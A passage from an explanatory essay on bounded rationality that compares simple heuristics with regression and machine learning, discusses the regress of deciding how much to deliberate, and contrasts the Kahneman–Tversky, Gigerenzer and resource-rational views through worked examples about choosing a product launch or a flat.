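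*Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) turns the idea into a practical regression method that starts from the weights that take-the-best or tallying would use. Its predictions stay close to the heuristic's when data are scarce, but can move away from them as data accumulate. This method is probably better than a pure heuristic for someone who has the software and some past data, though someone choosing between two flats on a doorstep has neither.

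### Comparisons with machine learning

Most published contests used older methods. *Why we need biased AI* (2022) lists several contests that simple rules won. In one, a test on 60 datasets, the last-purchase rule was more accurate than random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The paper favours combining heuristics with machine learning over choosing between them.

Machine learning does better when it can learn from many related cases. In the M5 forecasting competition of 2020, 5,507 teams predicted the sales of about 3,000 products in ten Walmart shops. The winner used machine learning and beat the best of the organisers' standard methods, a simple way of averaging recent sales, by 22%. But more than nine in ten teams failed to beat that standard method, so only the few who used complex methods very well gained an advantage from them.

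Newer systems may also reduce the heuristics' advantage with small samples. In 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues described TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial datasets. It predicted better than earlier methods, including ones based on decision trees, on datasets of up to 10,000 cases. Its training gives it something like the medium-strength prior that Parpart and colleagues recommend, because it learns which patterns are common before it is applied to the user's data. Better results than regression and random forests don't show that take-the-best would beat a system like this.

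### The Keys to the White House

A well-known use of tallying is the *Keys to the White House*, a system for forecasting American presidential elections. The historian Allan Lichtman and the geophysicist Vladimir Keilis-Borok drew it up in 1981. It consists of 13 true-or-false statements on matters such as whether the economy is in recession and whether the president is running again. If six or more are false, the forecast is that the party in power will lose. In 2022 supporters of simple rules were still citing the Keys as a success. In 2024 Lichtman used them to predict that Kamala Harris would win, but Donald Trump won.

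One miss doesn't prove the system useless, because even a method that is right 90% of the time will sometimes fail. By the usual count, Lichtman had predicted nine of the previous ten elections correctly. Someone tossing a coin would do that well only about 1% of the time, but most of those elections had a clear favourite by the autumn, so it would be fairer to compare his record with that of someone who always picks the leader in the polls.

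The Keys were weaker evidence for simple rules than they seemed, even before 2024. Their inventors chose the 13 statements and the limit of six to fit the 31 elections from 1860 to 1980, which is little more than two elections per statement. Equal weights prevent some overfitting, but not the overfitting that comes from choosing cues to fit past results. Several keys also require judgement, such as whether a candidate is charismatic. If Lichtman's judgement was good, it accounts for some of the correct forecasts, rather than the tally.

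### Conditions that favour simple rules

The contests suggest when someone can expect to do well with a few facts:

- *Few past cases.* Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth found in 1975 that equal weights tend to do well when there are no more than about ten cases per cue. With 13 cues, that means 130 cases or fewer.
- *Noisy outcomes.* Einhorn and Hogarth also found that equal weights do well when the cues together explain half or less of the differences in outcomes. Estimated weights then reflect too much chance.
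- *Redundant cues.* Suppose the true weights of two cues are 1.5 and 0.5, and Marta gives both a weight of 1. Her error is half the difference between the cues, so it disappears whenever they agree. The more often they agree, the less the weights matter.
- *One dominant cue.* If the best cue outweighs the rest together, looking at the rest can't improve the choice. The time since a customer's last purchase often comes close to this.
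- *An unstable environment.* Old data can mislead when conditions change, and a rule that uses only the latest data adapts at once.

Influenza is an example of the last condition. Google Flu Trends estimated the current level of flu in the United States from how often people searched for certain terms. It missed the start of the 2009 swine flu pandemic and later overestimated flu for long periods, and Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015. In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) found that a forecaster would have done better using only the most recent figure from doctors' reports. But David Lazer and colleagues had shown in 2014 that combining Google's estimates with those reports worked better than using either alone. The searches did contain useful information, but Google relied on them too heavily.

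None of these conditions guarantees that a simple rule will do better. Someone with enough past cases can set some aside, test both kinds of method on them, and use the better one. If Marta has too few past products for such a test, she probably also has too few to estimate weights reliably, which is a reason to start with the simple rule.

### A good prediction is only part of a decision

Apart from the 1/N studies, which measured what investors would have earned, most of these contests counted correct predictions. A retailer cares more about profit. Suppose a catalogue costs €1 to send, and a customer who is still active brings in €20 of profit, before that cost, if she receives one. The retailer should then send catalogues to anyone with more than a 5% chance of being active. If 15% of the customers who have bought nothing for nine months are still active, each catalogue sent to them earns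 0.15 × €20 − €1 = €2 on average. The last-purchase rule classifies 85% of these customers correctly, but the retailer loses money if it follows the rule and stops sending them catalogues. The Pareto/NBD model estimates each customer's probability of being active, which the retailer can compare with the 5% threshold.

Marta has the same problem with her two versions of the grinder. She can use take-the-best to judge that steel is likely to outsell plastic, but not whether steel has the one-in-three chance of success that would make it worth launching.

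## Deciding how much to deliberate

Before Marta picks a method, she has to decide how much trouble the choice deserves. Further deliberation, whether she thinks, calculates or gathers evidence, is worth its cost only if it is likely enough to change her choice for the better:

value of deliberating = chance that it changes the choice × average gain when it does

The market survey has a 56% chance of stopping the launch, and when it does, it saves Marta about €57,000 on average, so it is worth about €32,000. If it costs €10,000, she should buy it, because she comes out €22,000 ahead on average. At €40,000 she would lose €8,000 on average, so she should launch without it. With the same average saving, the survey would need a 70% chance of stopping the launch to be worth €40,000.

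The rule also covers thinking about facts a person already has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Leonard Savage's 1967 example of someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To follow the standard theory exactly, she would have to compute the digit. Suppose the prize is €10 and the computation takes an hour, which she values at €20. A guess is worth €1, so computing the digit would gain her €9 but cost her €20, and she should therefore guess. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that trying to do so would lead to a paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

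*Why Bounded Rationality?* (Conlisk, 1996) shows how an economist might include the cost of deliberating. The chooser has a rule of thumb that takes no effort to use, and effort moves her from there towards the best choice, with some random error. She picks the amount of effort that gives the highest expected payoff minus the cost of that effort.

Suppose Marta usually charges twice what a product costs to make, and this loses her €3,600 on average compared with the ideal price. If she spends *T* hours on analysis, the average loss falls to €3,600/(1 + T). Each hour costs her €100.

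| Hours of analysis | Average loss from the wrong price | Cost of the time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €3,600 | €0 | €3,600 |
| 3 | €900 | €300 | €1,200 |
| 5 | €600 | €500 | €1,100 |
| 8 | €400 | €800 | €1,200 |
| 17 | €200 | €1,700 | €1,900 |

Five hours of deliberation is best. If her time were free, she would deliberate indefinitely, and if an hour cost €3,600 or more, she would keep her rule of thumb.

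### Deciding how to decide

To find out that five hours is best, Marta has to know how quickly analysis improves her price. Working that out takes thought too, and so does deciding how much thought to give it. Conlisk calls the original problem P and uses F(P) for the problem that also accounts for the effort of solving P. But F(P) takes effort to solve too, which leads to F(F(P)), and so on without end. He asks why someone who can't find the best answer to P should be able to find the best answer to F(P), which is often harder.

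In the pricing example, the regress matters little. Any plan of three to eight hours costs Marta at most €100 more than the best plan, so if her first guess is in that range, she can't gain by spending another hour improving it. Thorstad (2022) makes the general point in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* that each further level takes much more effort to think through and soon brings little extra benefit. But Marta can't be certain that errors matter so little in her own problem.

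Herbert Simon's answer was to judge the procedure, and in 1976 he called behaviour procedurally rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation". Marta can deliberate appropriately without proving that no other amount would have been better. In 1983 the philosopher Jon Elster applied satisficing to the regress and said that at some level a person should stop deliberating and act. Thorstad agrees that a person should stop somewhere but doesn't think satisficing explains why. A satisficer has to set an aspiration level and an order of search, and she can deliberate about those too.

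Conlisk advises economists to study P and F(P) and, at least at first, ignore the higher levels. This advice helps someone building a model more than it helps Marta, but he also thinks that something other than optimisation, such as learning, has to end the regress.

Reinhard Selten's argument that nobody can optimise at every level goes further. It implies that bounded rationality can't just be optimisation that also accounts for the effort of thinking. Among the alternatives, *What is Bounded Rationality?* (Selten, 1999) gives special emphasis to aspiration adaptation. In a 1978 article, Selten had distinguished routine, imagination and reasoning, and proposed that a decision starts with routine determining whether to use the other two.

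This is close to the view that learned habits stop the regress. A shopper doesn't work out how long to think about a carton of milk, because she has bought hundreds and a glance has always been enough. According to Conlisk, such a habit will settle on the best amount of thought only if the person faces a long series of problems, the best amount is the same for each, and she finds it. Buying milk comes close to meeting these conditions, but launching a first product doesn't. Habits can explain why people stop thinking, but in a new situation people may stop at the wrong point.

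Some theorists have tried to follow the regress to its end. Lipman (1991) looked for a limit that already includes every level of deliberation. Such limits typically take uncountably many steps to reach, and Thorstad doubts that they describe a problem people face. He treats how to act, how to decide and how to choose a way of deciding as separate problems, each with its own answer. At a high enough level, the answer is to do nothing, since no deliberation there would be worth the effort. For Marta, this means making one rough estimate of what she could gain from more analysis and stopping when another round clearly wouldn't be worth it.

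Even one round can be too hard to do exactly. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, studies a chooser who knows how a piece of evidence came about but has no table of how likely that evidence is under each possible truth, such as an investor reading a company's accounts. Assuming a standard conjecture in computer science (P ≠ PP), Liu proves that no fast method can always find the choice with the highest expected utility, unless one action is best whatever the truth is. This result concerns the worst case, so many everyday problems may still be easy. Marta's survey is easy because the research firm told her its error rates. If there aren't too many possible pieces of evidence, a chooser can also get good results with high probability by simulating the evidence many times.

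### Whether people match their method to the task

In the 1980s John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson proposed measuring mental effort by counting elementary steps, such as reading a figure, adding two figures or comparing them. To weigh all five cues for her two grinders, Marta would read 15 figures (ten values and five weights), multiply ten times, add eight times and compare once, a total of 34 steps. With take-the-best, she would read four values and make two comparisons, a total of six steps.

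Their simulations showed that simple rules often save a lot of effort for a small loss of accuracy. When time was very short, some simple rules were even more accurate than weighing everything, because there wasn't enough time to finish the full calculation. People adapted similarly. In experiments published in 1988, participants who had 25 seconds to choose among gambles mostly worked faster. With 15 seconds, they also looked at less of the information and more often compared the gambles one feature at a time. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* describes a similar result in games, where players under time pressure shifted to strategies with fewer steps.

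Step counts may be a poor measure of effort, however. *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* points out that a neural network can compute a weighted average in parallel rather than step by step. If the brain does this, weighing five cues may take little more effort than looking at one. The count for take-the-best also leaves out the work of ranking the cues beforehand.

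#### Learning which strategy pays

Payne and his colleagues assumed that people already know roughly how much effort each strategy takes and how well it works. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto suggested in 2006 that people learn this from results, as *Neural Underpinnings of Decision Strategy Selection* explains. Their participants judged which of two companies was more creditworthy and then learned the correct answer. Over time, participants increasingly chose as take-the-best would when the best cue outweighed the others, and as if they were weighing all the cues when it didn't.

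People are slower to give up a strategy that has worked. Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer reported in the same year that participants adapted well to a new task but largely kept their routine after the researchers changed which strategy worked best. One would expect this weakness if habits stop the regress.

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths proposed in 2017 that people learn to predict from a problem's features how well each strategy will do and how long it will take, and use the one with the best balance. This is more flexible than learning which strategy works best overall. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) says the model captures how people's choice of strategy depends on context, improves with learning and carries over to new problems. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) applies the idea to how people reason about explanations of AI systems, and scores each strategy by the usefulness of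 the resulting decision minus a penalty for the time it takes.

*Older adults select different but not simpler strategies than younger adults* finds that in choices between gambles, older people used different strategies of similar complexity. If people chose strategies mainly to save effort, we might expect those with less mental capacity to use simpler ones. People who use a simple strategy may also be capable of using a more complex one, as *Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) argues about perception. Someone asked only for the most common colour in a group of circles doesn't need to keep track of the others, so such a test can't show that she is unable to. The paper's experiments therefore used tasks in which success increasingly depended on the whole mix of colours.

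#### Theories tested on thousands of problems

Small experiments can favour whichever theory their designers had in mind. Joshua Peterson and colleagues tried to avoid this in 2021 by collecting choices on almost 10,000 pairs of gambles. They used neural networks to find the best version of several theories of risky choice, including expected utility and Kahneman and Tversky's *prospect theory*. In prospect theory, people judge gains and losses from a reference point and give distorted weights to probabilities. Versions of it predicted choices better than expected utility did, but a less restricted network did better still, because people valued the same payoff or probability differently depending on the rest of the problem.

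The researchers then built a simpler model that was almost as accurate as the network. It combines two ways of valuing payoffs with two ways of weighting probabilities, in proportions that depend on the gambles on offer. This fits the idea that people change their method with the problem, but it isn't direct evidence, because the researchers recorded people's choices but not how they made them, and one flexible process could produce the same pattern.

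In 2025 Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues ran a similar study of two-player games, with more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 games. A neural network again predicted behaviour better than the leading theories. How well people reasoned about the other player and how well they responded depended on the complexity of the game.

### Three views of heuristics

Rival schools of bounded rationality all claim Simon as a founder. *Herbert Simon's spell on judgment and decision making* (Katsikopoulos and Lan, 2011) quotes Kahneman as saying that he and Tversky explored a territory Simon had defined. It also quotes Gigerenzer and Selten, who said that by bounded rationality Simon meant simple rules for searching and stopping, not irrationality.

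#### Heuristics cause predictable errors

Kahneman and Tversky held that people judge probabilities with heuristics that are usually useful but sometimes lead to large, systematic errors. They looked for departures from the standard theory. In one of their problems, a cab causes an accident at night in a city where 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time says the cab was blue. In 100 such accidents, the witness would correctly report 12 blue cabs and mistake 17 green ones for blue, so the chance that the cab was blue is 12 in 29, or 41%. People most often answered 80%.

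Critics replied that many errors come from how the questions are worded. In another problem, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and most judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, rewording the question to ask about frequencies cut the share who made this mistake from 77% to 27%. Kahneman and Tversky answered in 1996 that they had reported the benefit of frequencies themselves, and that other biases remain after the change. Conlisk reads the evidence as showing that practice and incentives weaken biases but usually don't remove them.

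#### Heuristics fit their environments

Gigerenzer argues that people have a toolbox of heuristics, and that how well each one works depends on the environment. In the right environment, a heuristic can be more accurate as well as quicker than a more complex method.

Having a toolbox of heuristics helps little if people pick the wrong one, and critics such as Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch complained that the toolbox theory doesn't specify how people choose. Julian Marewski and Lael Schooler replied in 2011 that memory and the environment often leave few heuristics to choose from. For example, someone who recognises both options can't use recognition to decide between them. Learning of the kind Rieskamp and Otto found can partly explain how people choose among the heuristics that remain. Katsikopoulos and Lan saw little progress in one exchange on this question, in which each side mainly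 argued that the other's model couldn't solve the problem.

#### Heuristics make the best use of limited computation

Lieder and Griffiths ask which way of thinking would give the best results for a mind with human limits, taking into account the time and effort that thinking requires. They call this *resource-rational analysis*. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) defines it as explicitly including a penalty for using mental resources in the chooser's utility function. One example is *anchoring*, in which people start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little. Each adjustment takes time and improves the estimate less than the one before, so stopping short can be the best use of their time.

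An analyst who can freely choose how much weight to give time and effort could defend almost any mistake this way. The regress also returns, because finding the best use of a limited mind can be harder than solving the original problem. Lieder and Griffiths answer that the researcher does this calculation, while people get near the result through evolution and learning. The researcher must also test the predictions that follow from the assumed weights. In 2018 Lieder and colleagues reported that anchoring increased when time was penalized more heavily and decreased when errors were penalized more heavily, as their model predicted. The weights are still difficult to measure independently, and most models rely on step counts like Payne's.

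#### Different predictions and different standards

The views make different predictions about higher stakes. If people save effort sensibly, they should think harder and make fewer errors when more money depends on the answer. If the errors come from how intuition works, money should help much less. Benjamin Enke and colleagues tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi and reported in 2023 that very high payments made people take 40% longer over their answers but improved them only slightly or not at all. The questions tested for errors such as anchoring and neglect of facts like the share of blue cabs. This result favours Kahneman and Tversky. A defender of Lieder and Griffiths can say that the students knew no better method to spend the extra time on, but would need separate evidence for that.

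Experiments on time pressure provide another test. Lieder and Griffiths predict that people will change strategy when time becomes more valuable, even if the environment stays the same, and these experiments support them. Gigerenzer puts more weight on which cues are reliable. Both views predict that people will gradually change strategy if the reliable cues change, so Rieskamp and Otto's results don't favour either.

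Other disputes are about which standard "rational" refers to, and no experiment can settle them. For example, Ana's €900 limit makes her reject a €905 flat that is five minutes from work. All three schools can agree on what she did and why. Someone who judges the single choice will call it a mistake, because by her own values she would gladly pay the extra €5. Gigerenzer would ask how well her rule works across the flats she is likely to see, and Lieder and Griffiths would ask whether a better rule would be worth the extra thought.

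Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that when thinking is more trouble than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Thorstad removes the paradox by judging the procedure separately from the choice it leads to. On this view, Ana followed a sensible procedure but made a poor choice. Two separate judgements are also more useful to her than a single verdict, because she can keep her rule and still take a second look at flats that only just fail it.

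### Questions to ask before picking a method

- *What would a mistake cost?* The size of the sums involved is a poor guide, because two expensive options may be nearly alike. Ana's two flats differ by only €20 a month in expected value, but if the bakery is noisy she will be €260 a month worse off there than by the park. If even the worst likely mistake costs less than an hour of her time, she should take the first acceptable option.
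- *What could she still learn?* She should try to name a finding that would change her choice and estimate how likely it is. If she can't think of one, more research won't help. If she can, and it is cheap to check, she should do that before she satisfices, tosses a coin or builds a decision tree.
- *Can she reverse the choice?* Suppose Marta could withdraw a failing grinder early and lose only €30,000. Launching would then be worth 0.4 × €200,000 − 0.6 × €30,000 = €62,000. She would launch even after an unfavourable survey, so the survey would be worth nothing. When trying an option is cheap and its results appear quickly, trying it often teaches more than further analysis.
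- *Will it recur?* An extra €50 of profit doesn't justify €1,000 of analysis for one product, but it does for 40 similar ones. Repeated choices with clear results also let her test a simple rule against a more complex one and form a habit worth keeping.
- *How good is the available advice?* She needs to know how often an adviser warns against bad options, whether he gains from her choice, and whether he knows what matters to her. Felix can replace much of Marta's own research, but Petra can't. If Marta can't tell which kind of adviser she has, she should ask for his reasons and check the one that matters most.
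- *Does anyone else have a claim or an opposing interest?* If several people have equally strong claims, she should consider a draw, and if an opponent would profit from predicting her, she should randomise. Otherwise a coin can do little for her except end the dithering.
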